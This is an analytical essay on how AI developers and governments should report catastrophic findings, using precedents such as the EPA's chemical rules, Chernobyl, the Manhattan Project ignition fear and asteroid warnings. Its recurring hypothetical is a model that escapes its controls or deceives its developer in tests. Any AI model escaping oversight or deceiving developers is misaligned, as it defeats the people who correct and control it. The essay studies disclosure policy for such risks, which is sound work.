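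The bill also sets no minimum probability for behaviour of this kind. A model that tried to escape once in a million trials would qualify, and so would one that tried every time and always failed. But if the staff reached their figure by reasoning about the model's abilities, without seeing it try to escape, they might have nothing to report under that part of the bill.

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the company has not lost control, because the network was a copy. If the model deceived its developer, it did so in a test, and the bill excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit.

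Warner's board would have to rediscover the problem through its own testing. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one escape, its testers would need to run about 3,000 trials in an equally realistic network before the release on 1 September. They could ask the company instead, as a good regulator would, but that depends on the powers the final bill gives them.

None of these rules would require anyone to tell the president. Under Moran's bill, a member of his cabinet would know within a week but could decide when, or whether, to tell him. California's governor would have no right to the summary, and no European head of government would automatically see the model report. A company that wanted a leader to know by the end of the week would still have to arrange it privately.

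### Over-reporting, self-incrimination and leaks

Critics say that if failing to report can cost a company US$2 million a day and a needless report costs nothing, its lawyers will send in every odd test result. O'Brien and colleagues note that the CyberTipline, which receives American reports of child sexual abuse material, has struggled with the volume. They recommend a common scheme for sorting reports by urgency and a more precise definition of what companies should send.

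The record of section 8(e) suggests that underreporting is a greater danger than overreporting, at least where inspectors rarely check. Companies held thousands of reports they had not submitted, while the EPA was receiving a modest number. An agency with enough experts to read the reports can handle many false alarms, though a president cannot. There are also far fewer frontier developers than chemical companies. A regulator could ask for one page at first, including the company's own view of how worried it is, and request more if the page warrants it.

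Self-incrimination is a harder problem. American companies have no constitutional right to withhold documents because they are incriminating, so courts would probably uphold a duty to report. But the duty could discourage companies from testing or from writing down what they find. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest protecting companies from liability arising from taking part.

Moran's bill would require developers to report dangerous findings before any harm occurs. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the report to regulate that developer or to punish it for anything except breaking the reporting law. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a danger to national security or public safety, and a court could still hold the developer liable on evidence from other sources.

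This part of the bill is mostly a good trade for the public, since an early warning is more useful than a fine. But a regulator that learned from reports that a company was careless would need other evidence to prove it before penalising the company. I expect the larger developers will welcome this provision more than the people who want them punished will.

The encryption case best supports the objection that reports could leak. Even a vague public notice unsettled markets, and a technical report would have been far more useful to a foreign spy. A duty to report creates another copy of the secret, and telling ten members of Congress creates several more. Kolt and colleagues list the ability to protect information first among the things a recipient needs. Moran's bill exempts reports from public records laws and gives the secretary 180 days to write rules for handling them.

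Companies can also leave the most dangerous details out of a first report. An official can start work knowing that a model escaped in 10 of 10,000 trials but not how. This does not always help, because a rival who learns only that a shortcut for breaking encryption exists knows where to look.

Confidentiality also makes an agency's neglect harder to see. The EPA published almost none of the warnings it received between 2019 and 2021, and for most of that time people outside the agency could not tell whether anyone had read them.

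## The view that telling the executive in private is not enough

A president can ignore a confidential warning as easily as an agency can, so some people want legislatures, other governments and the public to hear about a catastrophic finding too.

### Who wants wider disclosure

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok defended secrecy for individuals, who need some control over what others know about them. She was much more suspicious of government secrecy. It spares officials the criticism that might correct their mistakes, and it tends to spread from matters that need it to matters that are merely embarrassing. She concluded that people in power who want to keep a secret should have to justify it.

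Immanuel Kant had proposed a stricter test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it cannot be made public. The political theorist Dennis Thompson offered a more practical version in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), under which a government may keep particular facts secret as long as citizens can openly debate the rules for doing so. By that standard, the NSA could withhold the details of a weakness in encryption, but the White House would have to publish its framework for reviewing models.

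In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, an analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, jointly proposed in *Time* that AI developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model still under development. The two had disagreed over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. California's legislators expressed a similar aim in SB 53. In the copy published by AGORA, they wrote that the state needs to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks".

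### Why supporters don't trust one leader with a secret

A leader may prefer to exploit a danger rather than remove it. The NSA reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after someone had stolen the tool built on it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Many victims had not installed the patch, but they would have had years to do so if the NSA had told Microsoft earlier.

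People who know a secret finding could also profit from it. Someone who knew what the NSA was about to announce and bet US$1 million against bitcoin at the close on 1 December 2026 could have made about US$275,000 by the afternoon of 5 December. Nobody has reported such a trade. Telling legislators would not remove the temptation. In February 2020 Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth at least US$628,000 shortly before the market fell because of the pandemic. He said he had relied on public news, and prosecutors closed the case without charges.

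Other countries face the same danger without the same information. According to a Politico story summarised in Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), the NSA briefed Britain about the encryption findings, while European Union officials had to assess the risk and calm the public with little reliable information. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the Catholic University of Leuven, wondered whether researchers would ever see the algorithms and expected Europe to get the most important information late. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reported that European officials also fear having to depend on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their own networks are safe.

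The argument from consent is that people cannot accept or refuse a risk they have never heard of. It is strongest when knowing about the risk would change what they do. A journalist who learns that someone may later decrypt her messages can meet a source in person. If she learns that a model might escape its developer, she can only vote or protest, so consent to that risk has to be collective. Defenders of secrecy can answer that voters already let elected leaders keep some secrets on their behalf. But that answer does not cover people in other countries, such as Belgians, who did not elect the American leaders keeping the secret.

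### How disclosure can do harm

The case for private notice begins with the damage that true information can do. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set out to classify such risks, without weighing them against the benefits of openness. Three of his categories matter here:

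- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will succeed in building one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. An attacker has countless options, and a warning can show which of them deserves the effort.

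Even if a government hides the details, publishing the bare fact of a danger can therefore be risky, and the risk varies with the finding.

| Finding | What the bare fact gives an attacker | What the details add | What others can do with the bare fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers have found a shortcut for breaking common encryption | Evidence that the search is worth funding | The shortcut itself | Replace the encryption |
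| An unreleased model got past its controls in 10 of 10,000 trials | Very little | Methods that might work on real networks | Test similar models and demand an independent review |
| A released model gives expert help with a pathogen | The name of the model to use | Ways around its safeguards | Press the developer to withdraw it |

Withholding the details is sensible in all three cases, at least at first. In the pathogen case, the developer should also block access before anyone announces the problem, and blocking it might take hours or days. The finding that a model got past its controls in a test is the safest of the three to publish, though it would also embarrass its developer most.

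Keeping a finding private can also do harm. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the idea is valuable. Once the press reported that the NSA had asked leading companies to pause their work on code-breaking, any foreign agency could conclude that the work was valuable.

Another worry is that a public warning would cause panic. After the confused warnings of early December, even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to Caputo and colleagues. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who studied disasters for decades, found that people caught in them seldom panic and usually help one another. Markets are different, because a bitcoin holder who expects others to sell has good reason to sell first, even if she thinks the danger is small. Still, the December sell-off followed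 unclear warnings, so it is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a clear one.

The loss of candour is harder to dismiss. When the companies first told officials that they could plausibly break encryption, they were guessing about their own future abilities, and few companies would share such a guess if they expected to read it in the news. The warning stayed secret for months, an arrangement VandeHei calls "smart, proactive thinking". A law could compel companies to hand over test results, but it would be much less effective at getting them to share the kind of guesses that gave the government its earliest warning.

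### What the National Security Act requires

The United States already has a way to tell legislators about secrets. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of the House and Senate "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. Intelligence agencies must also give the committees information they request about those activities.

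The rules are more detailed for covert action, meaning operations to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each one in writing and normally report it to the committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he may tell only the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee). He must then give written reasons for the restriction and make sure the other committee members get a general description. After 180 days he must either give them full access or explain why he still cannot.

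Presidents have evaded or stretched these rules. In January 1986 Ronald Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned of them in November after a Lebanese magazine published the story. George W. Bush's administration described its warrantless surveillance programme to only a few members of Congress. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter.

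An AI company's test result is not an intelligence activity of the United States, so the Act does not by itself give Congress a right to hear about it. The Act would apply if the NSA began using a shortcut for breaking encryption to read foreign messages. Whether it applies is less clear when the NSA only examines a company's model or asks the company to stop a line of research.

A version for AI could remove that doubt by starting the duty when an agency receives a credible finding of catastrophic risk. Moran's bill does something close to this for ten members of Congress. Rockefeller's experience suggests adding cleared technical staff, because a senator who is told that a model got past its controls in 10 of 10,000 trials will need someone to explain whether the trials were realistic.

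Congress could also settle disputes that outsiders cannot. On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Two days earlier VandeHei had reported that the agency occasionally slowed unreleased models. A committee with access to the NSA's records could check both accounts.

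### Chernobyl and the duty to warn other countries

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 01:23 Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, heard of an accident within hours, though early reports played it down. Buses began evacuating the neighbouring town of Pripyat at about 14:00 on 27 April, more than 36 hours after the explosion. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, alerted staff to contamination on a worker's shoes. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got a denial. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences at 21:02 that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. Gorbachev did not address the public about it until 14 May.

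The delay mattered because radioactive iodine, which children take in through milk, loses half its strength every eight days, so most of the benefit of avoiding it comes early. Poland detected the fallout itself and from 29 April gave protective iodine to more than 10 million children. Its doctors needed to know only that the reactor had exploded, which Moscow could have told them two days sooner.

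Governments adopted a treaty five months after the accident. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give notice if a radioactive release "occurs or is likely to occur" and may cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. The state must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow up with details, including the "assumed or established cause", so it cannot wait until it is certain. Each party also names a contact point available at all hours.

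The convention came into force on 27 October 1986 and has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. Its limits are considerable:

- It sets no deadline in hours and no radiation level that triggers the duty, so the state where the accident happens makes the first judgement.
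- It contains no penalty, and a state can opt out of binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice.
- Notice of accidents outside the listed facilities and activities, such as those with nuclear weapons, is optional.
- It requires notice to governments and the IAEA, with no duty to tell the public, and a state can supply the details in confidence.

In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals in a 2019 study, but Russia has never acknowledged a release there.

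The convention also applies only once an accident has happened, so it doesn't cover a finding that one could happen. In 1983, tests at a reactor of the Chernobyl type in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power instead of reducing it. This flaw contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later. Even if the convention had existed in 1983, it would not have obliged the Soviet Union to tell anyone about those tests.

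A similar treaty would work fairly well for an AI model that had copied itself onto servers abroad. The developer's government would tell the others the time, the model, the suspected cause and the servers involved, and they could start looking. A treaty covering findings would be harder, because a weakness in encryption affects every country at once, including those most likely to exploit it, and notifying all of them would amount to publishing it. After a nuclear accident, a government can often tell from the wind which neighbours to warn first, and the warning does not help anyone spread the radiation. In either case, governments could easily copy the nuclear treaty's round-the-clock contact points, and they could agree on those first.

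### What California and New York keep secret

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not apply to reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks of internal use, or employees' reports of danger. According to AGORA's text, the legislators reasoned that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

From 2027, California's governor and legislature will both receive an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. The attorney general must send both a similar summary of employees' reports. The law does not require anyone to publish these summaries, but the exemption from public records requests does not cover them. The first summary of incidents need not mention the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of 2026, because the state decided that the breach fell below its threshold.

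New York's rules are similar. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from disclosure, and they stay exempt if the state's new office forwards them to another government body. The office's first annual report is due from January 2028 and will go to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of two committees, according to the New York State Senate. The opposition will receive it directly. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the office can also use regulations to require more to be published, including information about past incidents.

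Anonymising the reports may not hide which developer had the incident. NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports of aviation safety problems since 1976 and publishes them without names, which works because there are so many pilots. There are only half a dozen leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one it was. To prevent that, officials may have to make the summary so vague that nobody learns anything from it.

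The public learns more from a different part of SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* contrasts this with the EU AI Act, under which developers send such disclosures to regulators. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. The requirement covers only released models, so a developer that shelves a model because of an alarming result does not have to publish anything about it.

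### Telling several bodies in private and the public in outline

A compromise would give the full finding to the head of government, a small group of legislators from both parties, and the foreign agencies best placed to help. The public would get an outline. This would make it harder for a leader to suppress a warning, without giving attackers the details.

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it within six months, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 8 percent with eight people, 40 percent with 50, and 73 percent with one official in each of the 132 states that belong to the nuclear convention. The calculation shows why it is reasonable to accept the risk of telling eight legislators and a few allies in exchange for some oversight, while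 telling every government makes sense only if the fact could safely become public.

The encryption case came close to this compromise. Officials and some allies knew more than the public, which received a general warning. But VandeHei and Caputo and colleagues mention no briefing for Congress, and the public warning omitted what people needed to act. A better warning would have named the affected families of algorithms, set a deadline for ordinary organisations to replace them, and stated how confident the government was. Naming the families would have told attackers little, since Cloudflare's chief executive was already advising people to assume the worst about both main families.

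An immediate public outline is harder to justify for a model that got past its controls in 10 of 10,000 trials. Companies may produce many such results, most of them harmless, and people can do little about any single one. Legislators could hear about the result at once and the public some months later, on a fixed date unless the government gave legislators written reasons for delay. The 180-day review for covert action is a usable precedent.

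The executive would still write the outline, and legislators sworn to secrecy could not correct it if it misled people. Since 1976 the Senate has had a procedure for releasing classified information over a president's objection by a vote of the full chamber, but it has apparently never used that procedure.

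## How probable a catastrophe must be before a leader is told

Someone must decide whether a finding deserves a head of government's attention before anyone debates who else should hear of it. Most alarming results turn out to be harmless, and a president who heard about every one would have little time for other work. But a danger that could kill millions may be worth ten minutes of a president's time even if it is almost certainly not real.

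The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more damage a possible disaster could do, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. He was criticising commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, who had dismissed talk of AI catastrophe without asking how sure they would need to be to dismiss it safely. His principle supports a low threshold but doesn't specify how low. Setting the threshold also requires estimating the benefits and drawbacks of telling the leader.

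### A formula for the threshold

Telling a leader is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its expected cost:

p × r × L > C

- p is the probability that the catastrophe will happen if nobody tells the leader.
- L is the loss if it does happen.
- r is the share of that loss that telling the leader could avert, averaged over the things the leader might do.
- C is the expected cost of telling, including any harm from a mistaken response.

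Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold: p must be greater than C / (r × L).

Suppose the catastrophe would cost US$10 trillion. For comparison, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about US$16 trillion. If telling the leader would avert 1 percent of the loss on average, or US$100 billion, and a briefing costs US$1 million in preparation and the leader's time, the threshold probability is US$1 million divided by US$100 billion, or 1 in 100,000.

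Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the leader will overreact by ordering a shutdown that costs the economy US$100 billion. That adds US$1 billion to the expected cost of telling the leader, which raises the threshold a thousandfold, to 1 in 100, even though the danger has not changed.

| Loss (L) | Share averted (r) | Cost of telling (C) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$10 trillion | 1 percent | US$1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
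| US$10 trillion | 1 percent | US$1 billion | 1 in 100 |
| US$10 trillion | 10 percent | US$1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| US$1 billion | 1 percent | US$1 million | 1 in 10 |
| US$1 billion | 1 percent | US$1 billion | None, because telling always costs more than it saves |

The last two rows use the financial threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. On these figures, a danger that only just meets the definition is rarely worth a president's time, though an agency should still hear about it.

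Many realistic findings would fall between the two main thresholds. For example, if a company's staff put the chance that a model will escape at 2 percent, and the chance that an escape would cause a catastrophe at 1 percent, then p is 1 in 5,000. They should tell a leader who will calmly order a second test, but perhaps not one who is likely to shut down the industry by mistake. If the leader would do nothing, r is zero and there is no point in telling him at any probability.

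A company can't control how a leader responds, but it can make an overreaction less likely. A one-page note that reads "we are checking this and need nothing from you yet" has a lower expected harm than a request to halt all training by Friday, so the company can send it when the probability of catastrophe is lower. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because sending a real case home could be fatal, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Informing a leader is closer to emergency treatment, so it needs less evidence than ordering a company to stop work, which is closer to a criminal conviction.

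The threshold also depends on whose costs count. Suppose executives think there is a 10 percent chance that a briefing will leak and cut their company's value by US$14 billion. If they include that expected loss of US$1.4 billion in C, the threshold rises to 1.4 in 100, and they can justify silence as rational. A rule for AI would need to exclude such costs, much as the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on chemicals excludes economic benefits.

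The formula leaves out time. It compares telling the leader now with never telling him, but a company can often learn a great deal in another week of testing. Waiting makes sense if the danger isn't growing and the leader would still have time to act.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A developer may report that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, well below even the lower threshold. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why a leader should not take such a number at face value. It is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the number is sound, and arguments sometimes have hidden flaws. The full probability is

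P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the developer's calculation is flawed, and that if it is, the real risk is one in a thousand. The sound branch contributes 0.99 × 1 in a million, or about 1 in a million. The flawed branch contributes 0.01 × 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The lower threshold was 10 in a million, so allowing for error is enough to turn a finding that the leader need not hear about into one that he should.

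A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examined a safety argument for an American particle collider that put the chance of one kind of planetary disaster below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the argument's upper bound on the risk. A later paper found a gap in the collider's safety case after the machine had been running for five years, though the gap turned out not to matter.

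*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has a more extreme example. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, but nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail, and each can occur in AI testing. The calculation can be wrong, as when a script miscounts escapes in the logs. The model of the situation can be wrong, as when the mock network differs from the real one. The underlying theory can also be wrong, such as the belief that an AI system that behaves well in tests will behave the same way in use.

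The correction matters mainly for very small estimates, since a 1 percent chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10 percent. It also depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, which is the hardest part to estimate. If that risk were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only about 1.1 in a million. An independent check can also shrink the correction. If a second team reaches the same answer by a different method that also has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total again falls to about 1.1 in a million. This holds only if the methods are independent, and two teams that use the same mock network will share its faults.

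### The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the air

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, faced a small chance of a global catastrophe three years before they had a bomb to test. In the summer of 1942, about eight of them met at Berkeley to discuss the physics of nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the atmosphere, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If the heat of the explosion made enough of them fuse, the energy released could make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, and the reaction might spread around the world.

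Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, thought this serious enough to take to his superior, Arthur Compton, in person. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), he took a train to see Compton, who drove him to a lakeside holiday home in Michigan to talk. (Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but the other accounts fit 1942 better.) Compton later wrote that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Ord's *The Precipice*, as quoted by Salisbury CND (2025), Compton decided that unless the physicists reached a firm conclusion that the air and sea were safe, the bombs "must never be made".

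Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another member of the group, worked out whether the nitrogen nuclei could react in this way. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found it "just incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Bethe said Compton never saw the calculation and went on worrying.

The best-known analysis is a secret report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. It compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast hot electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if the heating outpaces this loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that the nuclei would react whenever they touched. The losses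 still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though only by a factor of roughly 1.6 at about 100 billion degrees, which is far hotter than the few million degrees to which a bomb heats the air.

That margin was arguably small for a calculation on which the world depended, and the report ended by recommending further work. In the early 1950s the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly to measure the reactions. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experimenters were not told directly why the measurements were wanted.

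### The "three in one million" figure

People who write about this episode often give the odds as three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. As quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

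If she was right, Compton had set a threshold like the one in the formula. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. A president could reasonably have wanted to decide himself whether to accept that risk.

But the figure is probably wrong. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the number in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. The figure has also changed in retelling, and an addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

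Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but his statement conflates two kinds of certainty. Whether nitrogen in the air can sustain a reaction is a fixed physical fact, but the physicists of 1945 still had to consider the chance that they had overlooked something. In March 1954, designers from the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction in one of the forms of lithium in the fuel. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

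Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists can miss a reaction in a serious experiment, but not that the ignition calculation was equally fragile. Castle Bravo's designers had to predict the bomb's yield accurately, whereas the ignition report only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and it used assumptions chosen to overstate the danger.

### Whether Roosevelt or Truman knew

No known document shows that anyone told President Roosevelt or President Truman about the fear of ignition. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said it was as close to certain as it could be that Truman did not know (*Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines*, Wiblin and Harris, 2018). *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) includes a list of facts drawn from *The Precipice*, which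 states more cautiously that, as far as anyone knows, the president never heard of the possibility. The caution is sensible because both presidents discussed the bomb in private conversations that left few notes, so the lack of a document does not prove that neither was told.

Ellsberg also said there was no evidence that anyone at a high level in Washington heard that the chance was real. Officials there did know that the question had been raised. James Conant, who helped to run the government's wartime research from Washington, watched the first test on 16 July 1945. The flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility he remembered his colleagues discussing. Robert Serber, who had been at the Berkeley meeting, recalled that the idea was included in a document sent to Washington, and that officials kept asking about it long after the physicists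 considered it settled. The warning seems to have gone no further than these officials, who were one or two levels below the president.

Serber's irritation shows that telling a leader has drawbacks even when nobody overreacts. Still, by 1945 the physicists could have explained in a paragraph what Teller had feared, why Bethe had rejected it and what nobody had yet measured. Truman could then have asked a few physicists outside the project to check the argument, which would have taken very little effort compared with what was at stake.

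It would also have mattered who wrote the paragraph. Ellsberg said that Enrico Fermi, perhaps the best experimental physicist on the project, put the chance of some overlooked effect at 10 percent. Bethe remembered that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and took bets on the end of the world to relieve the tension before the test. A president might have cancelled the test after hearing only Ellsberg's version, or dismissed the risk after hearing only Bethe's.

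Hitler is the only leader known to have heard of such a danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given no final answer when asked whether a chain reaction could be kept under control with certainty. Hitler therefore heard about the danger without a calculation of its probability.

### The 1 percent rule for asteroids

Astronomers have a published threshold for warning governments about asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a notice when an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the earth. The United Nations passes the notice to member states, and each government decides whether to tell its leader.

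Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and that it might hit the earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its notice on 29 January 2025, when the estimated probability of impact was about 1.3 percent. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February.

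For an asteroid that will miss, it is normal for the estimated chance of a collision to rise before it falls. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the earth is on that line. The earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is about 1.3 percent. Better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 percent. Eventually a measurement shortens the line so much that the earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. If the estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 objects at the 1 percent threshold will miss.

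Governments can tolerate that many false alarms because the notice mainly leads to more observation. Telescopes around the world, and later the James Webb Space Telescope, followed 2024 YR4, and no one had to evacuate. As the formula implies, more expensive steps have a higher threshold because acting on a false alarm costs more. The network recommends that governments start preparing on the ground only if the chance exceeds 10 percent and the impact is less than 20 years away.

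The 1 percent threshold also departs from Price's principle because it is the same for a 10-metre rock as for one a kilometre across. Under the principle, the threshold for the larger object would be far lower. Astronomers partly make up for this with the Torino scale, a separate measure of public concern that combines probability and energy.

The 1 percent rule for asteroids would be hard to copy for AI. Anyone with a good telescope can check an asteroid's orbit, and competent observers will get much the same answer because they apply the same laws of motion. An asteroid impact would also happen on one date, whereas a model may attempt a task millions of times. If a model escapes in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, the risk per task is 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 tasks is about 63 percent. A company could therefore stay below a 1 percent threshold by calculating the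 risk for each task separately.

### Four questions about disease

The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, avoid a numerical threshold. When a government learns of an unusual health event, it has 48 hours to assess it with four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
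4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. It doesn't have to estimate how probable an epidemic is. It must also give notice of four diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza, whatever the answers.

Officials can answer the questions quickly, before they know what they are dealing with. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia is both serious and unexpected, so two of the answers are yes on the first day. But the government still has to answer honestly. WHO's office in China first learned of the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the city health commission's website.

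WHO's director-general decides separately whether a notified event is an international emergency, after advice from a committee of experts. WHO declared only eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024. The threshold for telling specialists can therefore be low while the threshold for alarming the world is much higher, provided the specialists pass on what matters.

A version for AI might consist of four questions: would the harm be catastrophic if the finding were right, did the result surprise the company's own testers, could the danger spread beyond the company, and could a government help in a way the company could not? The table shows how both kinds of rule apply to three warnings.

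| Warning | More than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe? | At least two yes answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses in encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI found | Unknown, because nobody has published a probability | Yes, probably on all four |
| A model that got past its controls in 10 of 10,000 trials | It depends on how many tasks are counted and on what an escape would lead to | Probably |
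| A stranger's claim, without evidence, that a model will kill everyone | No | Yes, on the first and third |

The questions work better in the encryption case, because officials could have answered them on the day they heard. They work badly in the case of the stranger, because none of them requires evidence. Two yes answers may also be too few for AI, since almost any worrying result about a frontier model could be called catastrophic if true and capable of spreading, and companies would end up reporting nearly everything. Making the fourth question compulsory would help, because it is about whether telling the government could avert any of the loss, which is what r measures in the formula.

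### Whether anyone can put a probability on an AI finding

Critics of any numerical threshold object that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A researcher who says "2 percent" may mean little more than that she is uneasy. If the law required a number, a company that wanted to stay silent would give a low one.

Price replies that the problem is common to most serious risks. Decision-makers often have to rely on experts' rough and disputed judgements, and refusing to choose is itself a choice. His example is the space shuttle, for which NASA's managers put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight. After the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in catastrophic failure, so the engineers' estimate was much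 closer.

That example also supports the critics. Estimates from two groups in the same agency differed by a factor of 1,000, and a president who heard only the managers' figure would have been badly misled. This suggests that a warning should give the range of estimates and say who made each one, because a single average would conceal the disagreement.

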